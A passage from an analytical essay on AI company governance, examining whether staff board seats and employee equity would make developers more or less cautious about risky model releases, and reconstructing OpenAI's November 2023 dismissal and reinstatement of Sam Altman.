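A single scandal, such as Volkswagen's, can show that giving staff half the seats isn't enough to prevent serious harm to outsiders, but not that worker directors make such harm more likely. Showing that would require comparing how often companies with and without worker directors commit serious wrongdoing, including the many companies of both kinds that never have a scandal. Serious wrongdoing also happens without worker directors. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after a huge accounting fraud. It had avoided codetermination, and shareholders appointed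 its whole board, according to a post published by ECGI, a research institute on corporate governance. The presence of worker directors at Volkswagen is therefore not enough reason to blame them for the scandal there.

Volkswagen is also an unusual case of codetermination. openDemocracy notes that its labour representatives are so powerful that observers speak of "co-management". Few companies combine such strong labour representation with a controlling family and a state government that both want growth. Elson and colleagues blame all three features "in varying degrees" but do not separate their effects. Two staff directors on an American board of seven would have less power to cause or prevent such a problem.

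### Which AI risks staff would resist

The testers in the hospital example know about the danger before anyone at a hospital does. The engineers at Volkswagen also knew early but stayed silent, which shows that such knowledge may not reach the board. Other harms become visible only after release, when criminals find uses that no tester thought of. Staff directors would then know little more than what the newspapers report, and a director from a hospital might be more useful.

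Staff would suffer very little of the damage from the hospital-hacking model. Suppose that releasing it three months early brings in an extra $200 million, of which staff receive a tenth, or $20 million. Suppose also that it has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. If staff and their families suffer one ten-thousandth of that as patients, their expected loss is $10,000. As with the factory with the tall chimney, self-interest would lead staff to strongly favour release unless the victims can make the company pay.

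Staff have more to lose from a disaster that could kill everyone, which some AI researchers consider possible. They would still suffer only a tiny fraction of the total harm, but that fraction would include their own lives. For this kind of risk, they are more like the workers who breathed the factory's smoke. A researcher who expects to earn $500,000 from an early release, but believes it has a 1 percent chance of killing her and her family, has a strong selfish reason to vote against it.

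Workers at a polluting factory can smell the smoke, but AI staff have to estimate the chance of a disaster that would kill them along with the public, and AI researchers disagree widely about that chance. A staff director who puts it at one in a million could in good conscience vote for a release that a more worried colleague would oppose. Some may also think that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, in which case stopping their own would cost them money and protect nobody. Executives and investors would die in the same disaster, so they have as much reason as staff to prevent it. Staff directors could, however, add a better-informed view of how likely it is.

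Staff support for preventing harm also depends on whether that means fixing a product or giving it up. The Lower Saxony plants could fit filters and keep running, so works councils had reason to support that. At Volkswagen, obeying the law might have meant selling fewer diesel cars, which threatened the growth that staff wanted. Staff directors at an AI developer would therefore probably be most willing to support more testers, more computing power for safety research and delays too short to threaten jobs. They would find it harder to vote to abandon a profitable line of models that nobody knew how to make safe, though that decision might protect the public most.

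The choice of directors could offset some of this. Gelter speculates that directors appointed by unions may care more about wider political goals, while those who work for the company may focus on opportunities for their colleagues, possibly at outsiders' expense. Three union representatives on Volkswagen's board did not prevent the cheating, so appointing directors who don't work for the company does not guarantee that outsiders will be protected. Still, an outside safety researcher elected by staff would have less reason than an employee to overlook the harm an early release might do to a hospital.

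## How staff shareholdings change the incentive to take risks

The German employees whose directors protected jobs and avoided risky takeovers lived mainly on their wages. At OpenAI and Anthropic, many of the people who would elect staff directors own shares or options worth far more than a year's salary. They gain along with the investors if a quick release raises the company's value, so they have a reason to accept risks that employees with only a job to protect would refuse.

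### Pay in equity

AI developers compete for researchers partly by offering them equity. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share, which the employee usually receives only after staying for an agreed period, called the vesting period.

OpenAI's technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year in 2023, about a third of it in cash, according to Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force*. At the time, OpenAI used profit participation units instead of shares. When a planned tender offer valued the company at $86 billion, an engineer who had worked there for two years had roughly $8 million in these units.

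OpenAI's valuation has since risen about tenfold. Its staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion, and about $7 billion in August 2026, at $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Outside investors bought the shares in earlier sales, but OpenAI itself bought the shares sold in August, from current and former employees. Observers now expect the company to go public in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

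Anthropic's staff may be richer still. The company priced its shares at $83 for its stock-market listing in November 2026. At that price, the shares behind its employees' options and stock units were worth an average of $43.9 million per employee across about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is before tax and the cost of exercising the options, which averages $2.91 a share. The prospectus gives only totals, so a typical employee may have much less than the average. The whole company was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its second day of trading, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

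The stock units made up about $85 billion of the staff's total, and none had vested by 19 November. They averaged $16 million per employee, and people normally forfeit unvested units if they leave or lose their jobs. A staff director who opposed the chief executive over a release could therefore risk losing far more than a salary.

Staff who do not work on products can also hold large stakes. In May 2026 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The American Bazaar reported that he confirmed, under questioning by Musk's lawyers, that his stake was worth more than $10 million. Achiam also testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he had called Musk's hurried approach to advanced AI "reckless", and Musk had called him a jackass. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, afterwards gave Achiam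 a trophy engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2018, so Achiam had no shares to lose by speaking up. The episode is good evidence that researchers will challenge a powerful person over safety. It is harder to know whether they would do it as readily with $10 million at stake.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion of these stakes by June 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*), but many Anthropic employees kept their shares. A staff sale earlier in 2026 fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because employees expected a better price after the listing, as 金融界 notes. In July, private trades valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $908 billion, yet almost nobody wanted to sell Anthropic shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Some employees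 may have waited for tax reasons. Still, people who turn down a chance to sell usually expect the price to rise, and a vote to delay a release could keep it from rising.

### When a shareholder would approve a risky launch

A simple calculation shows how equity can change a vote. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real AI system. Suppose a company is worth *V*, and a fast launch would raise its value by a fraction *g*. With probability *p*, however, the launch causes a disaster that destroys the company and costs outsiders *D*. A shareholder who cares only about the average financial outcome, whom economists call risk-neutral, approves the launch if

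(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*)*V* > *V*, that is, *p* < *g* / (1 + *g*).

Someone who also counts the outsiders' losses subtracts *pD* from the left-hand side, and approves only if

*p* < *g* / (1 + *g* + *D*/*V*).

Suppose the launch would raise the company's value by a fifth, and the disaster would cost outsiders 20 times what the company is worth. The shareholder accepts a risk of up to 16.7 percent, while the person who also counts outsiders' losses accepts at most 0.94 percent. If the true risk is 5 percent, shareholders favour a launch that on average does far more harm than good. The shareholders' limit is the same for staff and investors, however many shares they hold.

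An employee with a wage and no equity gains nothing if the launch raises the share price, but loses her job if it ends in disaster. She therefore opposes the launch whenever the probability of disaster, *p*, is above zero, unless waiting also threatens her job. German worker directors represented people in roughly this position, so their caution may not transfer to a developer whose staff own a lot of equity.

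The two limits differ most when the harm is very large compared with the company. At Anthropic's value of $1.6 trillion, a loss 20 times as large would be $32 trillion, or about a year's output of the American economy. If the hospital-hacking model did $1 billion of damage and also destroyed the company, the two limits would be almost identical, because the company's loss would be far larger than the hospitals'. This method also treats a dollar gained by an investor as making up for a dollar lost by a hospital, which many people would reject.

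Shareholders accept more risk if the company would survive the disaster, as Volkswagen survived its emissions scandal. If the company would lose only a fraction λ of its value, they approve when

*p* < *g* / (*g* + λ).

If *g* is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, their limit rises to 67 percent. Someone who counts outsiders' losses of 20*V* would still accept no more than about 1 percent. Laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause raise λ, giving shareholders, including staff, more reason to be careful.

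Competition also makes shareholders accept more risk. Suppose waiting would reduce the company's value by a tenth because customers would move to a rival. The risk-neutral shareholder in the original example would then compare the launch with 0.9*V* instead of *V*, and accept a risk of up to 25 percent. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own but will do so as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Staff who share the company's position could care a great deal about safety and still vote against a delay that affected only their own company.

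### What else staff would lose

Employees can also lose their jobs or be harmed in the disaster themselves, and most would feel terrible about hurting strangers. Let *E* be the value of an employee's equity stake, and let *L* be what all these other losses would be worth to her in money. She gains *gE* if the launch goes well and loses *E* + *L* if it goes badly, so she approves if

(1 − *p*)*gE* > *p*(*E* + *L*), that is, *p* < *g* / (1 + *g* + *L*/*E*).

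The table gives the highest risk she would accept when *g* is 0.2. A loss of $1 million might represent losing a good job that would be hard to replace, and a loss of $20 million might also reflect a strong wish not to harm anyone. The last row uses the average holding at Anthropic.

| Equity stake | Highest risk if she would also lose $1 million | Highest risk if she would also lose $20 million |
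|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| $1 million | 9.1% | 0.94% |
| $10 million | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| $43.9 million | 16.4% | 12.1% |

A larger shareholding can change an employee's vote even if her values stay the same. An employee with a $1 million stake, who regards a disaster as a personal loss of $20 million beyond that stake, accepts a risk of up to 0.94 percent. Someone who counts all the harm to outsiders has the same limit. If her stake grows to $43.9 million, she accepts almost 13 times as much risk. To keep her limit at 0.94 percent, she would have to put her loss beyond the stake at $878 million instead of $20 million.

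That figure is less absurd if the disaster might kill her and her family, and her estimate of *p* may then matter more than the size of her stake. But the stake can also influence her estimate, because someone who stands to gain millions from a release has a motive to believe an optimistic one.

Having most of her wealth in one company could make her more cautious. Suppose she has $10 million in shares and $1 million in other savings, and that each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. Economists describe this attitude with a logarithm. She has $11 million now, and would have $13 million after a successful launch and $1 million after a disaster. Ignoring her other losses, she approves if

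(1 − *p*) ln 13 + *p* ln 1 > ln 11, that is, *p* < 6.5 percent.

This limit is a good deal stricter than the risk-neutral limit of 16.7 percent but still about seven times the limit that counts outsiders. Anthropic's staff have also been reluctant to sell their shares, which suggests that many of them worry less about concentrated wealth than assumed in this calculation.

Options can weaken such caution, as they can for executives, if their purchase price is close to the current share price. This probably doesn't apply to most of Anthropic's options, because their average purchase price is only $2.91. An option to buy an $83 share at that price is already worth about $80, and nearly all of that would disappear in a disaster. A risk-neutral owner of such an option would accept a risk of about 17.2 percent, barely more than a shareholder would. Restricted stock units also lose all their value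 if the company fails, so their owners have roughly the same incentives as shareholders.

Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At $83 a share, each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. These pledges would not change the risk-neutral limit, which does not depend on the number of shares. They might make a founder bolder, though, because a charity can make good use of a tenth billion dollars that a rich individual would hardly notice.

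On the other hand, someone willing to give away $16 billion probably cares about strangers, and would count harm to them as a large personal loss. The pledges are therefore better evidence of the founders' values than of their financial incentives. The founders' special share also lets them keep their controlling vote even if they give away 98 percent of their shares, so they could govern the company with a much smaller financial interest in it. An ordinary employee who gave away her shares would gain no extra influence.

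### Studies of shares and options

Research on ordinary companies suggests that employee shareholders can be cautious. *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) found that listed American companies in which employees had substantial voting stakes took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets and grew more slowly than others. According to Lin and colleagues, the study also found that these companies had lower market values. Faleye and colleagues think that employees use their votes to protect their wages and their shares together, even when other shareholders would prefer a bolder strategy.

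This fits the calculation if most of those employees had more to lose from their jobs than from their shares, even though it seems to contradict the idea that equity makes staff accept risk. Suppose a worker owns $50,000 of stock and would lose $500,000 in future pay if the company failed. Her *L*/*E* is 10, and with *g* at 0.2 she accepts a risk of no more than 1.8 percent. An AI researcher with $10 million in shares who could quickly find another job has a much lower ratio. The study gives good reason not to assume that every employee who owns shares wants to gamble, but it is only weak evidence that AI staff would be careful.

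Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Lin and colleagues caution that most employee stakes are small, and that the companies with them may have differed from others to begin with. For example, a slow-growing company might have given its workers shares in return for lower wages, in which case the shares did not cause the slow growth.

Options appear to have a different effect. Chang, Fu, Low and Zhang (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies innovated more when they gave more options to employees below executive level. They concluded that the options worked mainly by encouraging employees to take risks, and less by rewarding good performance. AI developers resemble these companies more than a manufacturer with a staff retirement plan. But the risk in the study was that a research project might fail and waste the company's money,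 which is usually worth taking. A project that succeeded and then harmed people outside the company would have counted as innovation in the study.

The evidence that German worker directors reduce risk is uneven. An early study by Benelli, Loderer and Lys found effects in that direction, but Lin and colleagues quote a description of them as "very weak and rarely statistically significant". Lin and colleagues found clearer effects with more data. Neither study covered people with tens of millions of dollars in company stock.

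*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that powerful employees and investors can pull an AI developer towards profit even when its legal structure commits it to a social purpose. The calculation above gives one reason to expect this, since staff with large stakes have nearly the same financial interests as investors. These staff are also hard to replace, so a board that wants to slow down may have to worry about both groups leaving. OpenAI's staff had a tender offer to protect when they demanded Altman's return in November 2023, though they may have had other reasons too.

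Companies with wealthy staff sometimes accept delays. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, safeguards against the theft of its models held up frontier training by more than a month. The delay was a sacrifice, but theft would hurt shareholders as well as the public. A delay that protected only outsiders would be a better test, especially if the staff had to vote on it.

### Reducing the conflict of interest

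Giving each employee one vote stops the richest from outvoting everyone else, but it may not change the result much. In the table, an employee who would lose only a job worth $1 million accepts a risk of 15.4 percent with a $10 million stake and 16.4 percent with a $43.9 million stake. Giving these two people equal votes would favour a risky launch about as much as letting the richer one dominate. One vote per person would help more if many voters, such as recent hires or contractors, had little or no equity.

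Staff directors could instead step aside when the board votes on a release, as directors often do when they have a personal interest in a decision. American corporate law does not usually treat owning shares as such a conflict, because shares are supposed to give directors the same interests as the stockholders, so a developer would need its own rule. On the earlier board of three investors, two mission trustees and two staff directors, if only the staff stepped aside, the investors could outvote the trustees three to two. If the investors had to step aside too, the trustees would decide, provided they owned no shares. The staff directors could still present the testers' findings before leaving the room.

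Another possibility is to cap what employees can earn from their shares. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns through what it called a "capped profit" company, but switched to ordinary shares in the 2025 restructuring. A cap makes people more careful only when they are close to reaching it. If an employee could gain at most another 5 percent, her risk-neutral limit would fall from 16.7 to 4.8 percent. Once she reached the cap, she would be like a bank, with nothing more to gain from success and a lot to lose from failure. A cap of ten times her present wealth would have no effect on the launch in the example. A low cap would also make it hard to recruit researchers when competitors offer unlimited gains.

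Letting staff sell shares early seems like an easy way to weaken their interest in a high share price, but selling only some of them could make staff less cautious. Take the employee with $10 million in shares and $1 million in savings, who would accept a risk of 6.5 percent. If she sells half her shares and pays no tax, she has $5 million in shares and $6 million in savings. A disaster would now leave her with $6 million, while a successful launch would bring her total to $12 million. She approves if

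*p* < ln(12/11) / ln(12/6),

which is about 12.6 percent. Because she can no longer lose nearly everything, she is more willing to gamble with what remains.

Savings might also change her behaviour, because someone with $6 million in the bank can resign over a dangerous release, or vote against the chief executive, without worrying about her mortgage. Selling all her shares would remove her financial reason to favour the launch, at least until the company gave her more.

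Making staff wait longer before they sell their shares gives them a reason to avoid a scandal in the meantime, as a deferred bonus does, but it also prolongs their interest in a rising share price. Anthropic considered an unusually long lockup, a period after a listing in which existing shareholders may not sell, before it listed, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

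The most direct remedy is to choose representatives who own no equity. Anthropic applies this rule to the trustees who elect most of its directors, and a developer could apply it to staff directors too. Employees might elect an outside researcher, or a colleague who agreed to give up her shares when she joined the board.

Few employees would volunteer for the board if they had to forfeit $16 million in unvested stock. The company could solve this by paying the new director the stock's current value in cash when she took office. She would keep her knowledge of the models and her contacts among the testers, but would no longer gain from a higher share price. The company would also have to promise not to give her new shares afterwards, because otherwise she could expect to be rewarded for her votes.

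Her voters would still own shares and could replace her if she cost them money. A single long term without re-election would protect her better than a short term. She might also be too cautious. A director with nothing to gain from a launch may oppose it even when the risk is 0.5 percent, which in the example is low enough to make the launch worthwhile for everyone combined. That seems a minor problem on a board where most other directors would profit from the launch.

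## What OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, and why

The three independent directors who helped dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 owned no equity in OpenAI, but many of the staff stood to lose millions of dollars if the company's value fell. Within five days, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the three independent directors had lost their seats.

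### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. The only reason it gave publicly, in an announcement that day, was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Four directors made the decision. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

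The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as OpenAI's president. He resigned within hours. "Based on today's news, I quit," he wrote to employees, Fortune (2023) reported.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Soon afterwards Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues for a new AI unit, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

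The staff letter circulated on Monday 20 November. More than 500 people had signed it by late morning in New York, and 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati signed and, more surprisingly, so did Sutskever. The other three directors were still refusing to give in that evening and were prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit.

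The board gave way within two days. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November but did not regain his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after outside lawyers concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

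### What staff demanded and what they knew

In the letter, staff demanded that every director resign and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them it had jobs for all staff. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They asked for new independent directors but not for board seats of their own.

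OpenAI's staff knew very little about why the board had acted. Altman's dismissal had surprised them, and an internal memo said only that the reason was not malfeasance. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

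McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup," The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. If those reports were right, many employees heard a vivid account from the two men who had lost their posts but only one vague sentence from the board.

Most of what the public knows about the board's reasons came out later, much of it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She said the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to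 the board in which he described a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman set his executives against one another. McCauley said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them.

One incident directly concerned safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him. Most of the staff who signed the letter would not have known about this.

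Altman denied deceiving the board. "Clearly there was a breakdown of trust between me and the board," he testified, and he said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on who was right. The testimony also comes from a lawsuit in which Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest. But the accounts of Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati broadly agree, and two of the four had helped to bring Altman back.

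### A threat instead of a vote

OpenAI's employees had no vote on any of this, and the directors could legally have ignored them. The staff had power because OpenAI would be worth little without them, and because Microsoft's offer to hire them made it believable that they would all leave at once.

For most employees, leaving alone would have been a bad deal. Suppose that an employee's stake is worth *E* if everyone stays, and that it loses value in proportion to the fraction *k* of her colleagues who leave. Let *M* be the value of whatever Microsoft would give her on top of her present salary. If she stays, her stake is worth (1 − *k*)*E*, so she does better by leaving when

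*M* > (1 − *k*)*E*, that is, *k* > 1 − *M*/*E*.

Suppose, for illustration, that her stake is worth $8 million and Microsoft's package is worth $2 million to her. She should then leave only if she expects more than 75 percent of her colleagues to leave too. A walkout by one employee in ten would mainly have hurt those who left. But once 97 percent had signed, leaving was the better choice even for someone who would have preferred everyone to stay.

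This explains why the number of signatures mattered, and why such a threat is hard to use for safety. It works only if nearly everyone agrees and another employer is willing to hire them all. Microsoft had commercial reasons to make the offer. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's company, and that "we wanted to hang on to the band". A competitor would be unlikely to make the same offer to 700 people because they had refused to release a profitable model. A few safety researchers could easily find other jobs, but their departure would not threaten the company's existence.

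Board seats would give staff a different kind of power. A staff director can vote against a release even if only a tenth of the workforce is worried about it, at least until the next election. Staff could also still threaten to leave, so an employer would have to take account of both. Even without a seat, staff have some informal influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a later dispute in which they used it.

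### Money

When the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Thrive had not yet sent the money. It planned to go ahead if Altman came back, and a source cited by the South China Morning Post said that his absence could jeopardise the sale. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without him. The sale went ahead after he returned.

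So the staff had a large and immediate financial reason to sign. That reason probably doesn't explain the letter by itself, because all but 23 of the 770 employees signed. If 100 of them were recent hires with nothing to sell, at least 77 of those hires signed, and the pending sale cannot have been their main motive. Nobody has published the real number of such employees, and recent hires also had future gains to think about.

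The letter also doesn't show what staff would have done without the sale. Money, loyalty and fear for the company were all reasons to want Altman back, and 97 percent of staff signed, which leaves hardly any non-signers to compare them with. A test would need a case in which staff knew that the financially attractive choice was clearly different from the one that protected the company's mission.

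### Loyalty to Altman

The best evidence of loyalty is that three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned along with Brockman on the first night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They gave up valuable jobs, which the employees who signed Monday's letter would lose only if the board rejected their demands and they carried out their threat to quit. Over the weekend many employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several of them with hearts. These posts are weaker evidence because they show that employees were coordinating, but not how each of them felt.

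Loyalty to Altman does not explain well why the two best-known signatories, Sutskever and Murati, signed the letter. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying. Murati described "chaos" and distrust among top executives under Altman, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. If people with such a low opinion of Altman wanted him back, other employees may also have signed for reasons that had little to do with trusting him.

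### The board's silence

The directors' silence understandably angered people. The board had removed a popular chief executive, replaced his successor after two days, and told the staff almost nothing. Shontell noted that the petition's signers complained that the board had not clearly stated its reasons.

The directors may have had reasons to be vague. A long pattern of small deceptions is hard to describe in a press release, and a full account would have exposed the executives who had complained in confidence. Saying more might also have led to a lawsuit.

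A better explanation might not have been enough, though. Sutskever knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, having written much of it down, and he still signed. By Monday he thought the company was about to collapse, and evidence about Altman's honesty did nothing to prevent that. An explanation would have had to reach the staff on Friday, before they started to organise and Microsoft offered jobs. Even then, some might have dismissed it as part of the coup.

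### Pressure from colleagues and investors

Anyone could see who had signed and who had not. The Irish Times reported that Sutskever came under growing pressure from staff over the weekend to change sides. In 2024 Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had lost her board seat because of the letter and had an interest in explaining it this way, but the fear would have been reasonable, because once Altman seemed likely to return, employees who refused to sign risked trouble with their future boss.

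The letter is therefore a poor guide to how staff would have voted in a secret ballot. Altman would probably still have won, since fear is unlikely to explain nearly all of the 747 signatures. But his margin might have been much smaller, and employees with doubts might have voted for a compromise, such as an investigation before any decision on his return.

Investors were involved too. Shontell, who edits Fortune, wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the petition. She did not name the firm or her source, so this is suggestive at best. If she is right, the most famous example of staff power at an AI developer depended partly on the power of investors. The rest of the investors' campaign is better documented. Some considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board, and others explored legal action. Vinod Khosla,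 an early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit.

### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati made a similar claim in June 2026, telling a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Both were speaking two and a half years after the events, and their accounts reflect well on themselves. But Toner remembers Murati as waiting to see how things would turn out, without realising that she was the one deciding it.

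Even so, OpenAI was in real danger of losing staff and customers. Competitors were recruiting its researchers by Monday, and Salesforce offered to match their pay. Some customers were approaching the rival developers Anthropic and Cohere. Nadella testified that he had also worried about employees leaving en masse.

But the company was in danger mainly because its employees might leave, as they threatened to do in the letter. Each of them had reason to fear that the others would go, and Microsoft's offer made that more likely by giving everyone a safe place to work. An employee who dreaded working for Microsoft could still sensibly sign a letter threatening to join it, if she thought the threat would succeed and nobody would have to move.

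Staff also wrote that the directors had told senior managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This was a coherent position for the board of a charity, because OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity and closing the company could do that in some circumstances. It was also a very alarming thing to tell people whose jobs, savings and life's work were in the company.

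Fear that the company would collapse probably explains the letter better than any other single motive, since it is the only one that also explains why people who distrusted Altman signed. For staff with large stakes, this fear was hardly separate from concern about money, because a collapse would have made their shares worthless.

### A safety check defeated, or a mistake corrected

On one reading, the staff overrode a safety check that was working. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. Directors without equity concluded that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, which would make it impossible to supervise the release of dangerous models. They used their main power, which was to dismiss him, and chose a successor partly because he took the dangers of AI seriously. Staff and investors together reversed the decision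 within days.

Later events partly support this reading. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, and she left. It also disbanded a team that worked on keeping such systems under human control. But a company can reorganise its safety work for many reasons, and nobody knows whether the old board would have prevented these changes. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024, testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit before safety.

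The dismissal also had less to do with safety than people often assume. Toner and McCauley talked mostly about honesty and oversight, and Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The board was not deciding whether to approve a dangerous release that weekend. The staff were defending a chief executive, and most had no reason to think they were choosing speed over caution.

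On the other reading, the staff corrected a badly handled decision. The directors surprised their largest investor, had no successor who would stay loyal to them, and could not or would not explain their decision to the staff. Directors who plan so poorly may also judge other matters poorly. The lawyers' conclusion in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal fits this reading. The board may still have had good reason to remove him, however, and OpenAI never released a written report of the investigation.

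The staff's demands count against this second reading. People who objected mainly to the process could have demanded an explanation or an independent inquiry. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within his first 30 days, and the staff demanded the directors' resignations anyway. They had some reason not to wait, because OpenAI might not have survived a month of uncertainty while competitors recruited its researchers. Still, they insisted on reversing the decision before anyone had examined the reasons for it.

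The two readings are compatible. The board made serious mistakes, and the staff's remedy removed most of the directors who were willing to stand up to the chief executive. Future directors may respond by preparing a dismissal more carefully, or they may conclude that they cannot dismiss a popular chief executive at all.

### If staff had elected a third of the board

If OpenAI had followed the German one-third rule, its board would probably not have learned much more about Altman's conduct, because Sutskever and Murati had already told it a lot. A staff director might have checked particular claims, for example by asking the reviewers whether a model had been through the safety process.

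The board seems to have badly underestimated how employees would react. A director recently elected by the staff could have warned it. The board might then have prepared a fuller explanation, lined up a successor whom employees respected, or suspended Altman during an inquiry instead of dismissing him.

Staff directors could also have defended the decision to their colleagues, if they had agreed with it. Confidentiality might have stopped them from going into detail, but "I have seen the evidence, and I voted for this" is more convincing from someone the staff elected than from an outsider.

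Whether the board could have acted without the staff representatives depends on whose seats they took. Before the dismissal, the board had six members: Altman, Brockman and the four directors who removed them. A majority could act in writing, without a meeting. The assumption behind the table is that each of those four would have voted the same way if they had kept their seat.

| Board | Directors | Votes needed for dismissal | Staff votes needed |
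|---|---|---|---|
| The actual board | 6 | 4 | None |
| Staff replace Altman and Brockman | 6 | 4 | None |
| Three staff directors join the existing six | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Staff replace two independent directors | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Take the nine-member board, on which the four needed one more vote. If each staff director independently supports dismissal with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of the three does is

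1 − (1 − *q*)³.

If *q* were 3 percent, the share of employees who did not sign the letter, the chance would be about 9 percent. But staff signed the letter when they knew almost nothing and the company seemed to be collapsing. Staff directors would have read Sutskever's memo in calmer conditions. If that raised *q* to 30 percent, the chance would be 66 percent.

Staff directors would also have made secrecy harder. The board gave Altman only minutes' notice. Three more people would have had to keep the plan from a chief executive who was also their boss, and a single leak would have let him start organising before the vote. A board that feared a leak might never have raised the idea of removing him, or might have discussed it without the staff directors.

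Sutskever was the closest thing OpenAI had to a staff director, although nobody had elected him. He worked on the models, knew the executives and sat on the board. He gave the other directors information they would have struggled to get elsewhere, as supporters of staff directors hope such directors will do. He also voted to dismiss his own boss. His colleagues then turned against the decision, and within three days he had apologised and signed their letter. An elected director would have been under at least as much pressure to follow them, and Sadowski's evidence from Germany suggests that worker directors seldom oppose management without the support of other workers.

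But staff seats might have made the reversal less destructive. After the dismissal, seven of the nine directors would have remained. If the three staff directors had sided with other employees and Sutskever had changed his mind, as he did in reality, they would have had a majority of four. They could have reinstated Altman on Monday without employees threatening to resign en masse, and Toner and McCauley could have stayed on the board to keep overseeing him. Altman might have refused, since he repeatedly insisted that the directors who had removed him resign. But the staff directors would have had to choose between his terms and a board that could still check him, and they could have read the memo before deciding.

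## Petitions, resignations and union organising by AI staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back their chief executive. Since then AI staff have more often opposed their employers' plans, usually in much smaller numbers. They had no vote on any board, but their demands and how much they risked for them suggest how they might use one.

### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

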